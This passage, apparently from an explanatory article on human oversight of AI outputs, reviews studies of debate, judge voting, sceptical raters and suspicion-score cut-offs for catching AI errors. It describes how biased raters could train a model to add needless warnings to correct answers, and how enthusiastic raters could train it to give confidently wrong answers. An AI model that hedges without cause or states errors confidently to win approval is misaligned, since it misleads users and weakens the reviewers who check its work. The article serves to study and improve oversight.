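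Carro and colleagues report larger gains from voting for human judges, but most of the gain came from the debate. Accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% with voting afterwards. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added little. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65%, and letting people discuss the question made no difference.

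### The case against hiring sceptics

A simpler way to catch more errors would be to hire people who distrust AI. This could be sensible where a missed error would be very harmful, but false alarms become a problem when the AI is usually right. The invented sceptic flagged 75% of wrong emissions figures and 42% of correct ones. At those rates, if the AI is wrong one time in 20, only about one in 12 of the sceptic's flags will be a real error. Whoever investigates the flags may soon stop taking them seriously.

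False alarms can do more lasting damage if a developer uses the ratings to train a model. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out across many ratings, but a shared bias doesn't. Suppose sceptical raters approve 80% of correct answers that come with a warning about possible errors, but only 60% of correct answers without one. Training on their approvals will push the model to add warnings even to answers that are certainly right. Enthusiasts could cause the opposite problem by rewarding confident errors.

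A rater's general strictness matters less if the task is to choose the better of two answers, because a rater who dislikes both has to pick one anyway. But a preference for hesitant answers would still affect the choice.

One result is more favourable to sceptics. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted those views, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued against the person's first answer. When that answer was right, the sceptics kept it 61% of the time, compared with 40% for the mainstream group. When the adviser was right, the sceptics accepted its answer almost as often (72% compared with 78%). So they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, not just more stubborn. But they were sceptical about medical authorities, which isn't the same as being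 sceptical about AI, and the groups were small.

The difference between the groups nearly disappeared when two AIs debated the claim. The sceptics were then right 69% of the time and the mainstream group 71%. Employers may therefore have less need to hire sceptics if their evaluators hear both sides.

An employer can also make reviews stricter without replacing the reviewers. If reviewers give suspicion scores, the employer can investigate everything above 30 instead of everything above 60. This works only if outputs with higher scores are more likely to contain errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. But many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were highly confident in code that still contained a bug, and lowering the cut-off won't catch an error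 that the reviewer never suspected.
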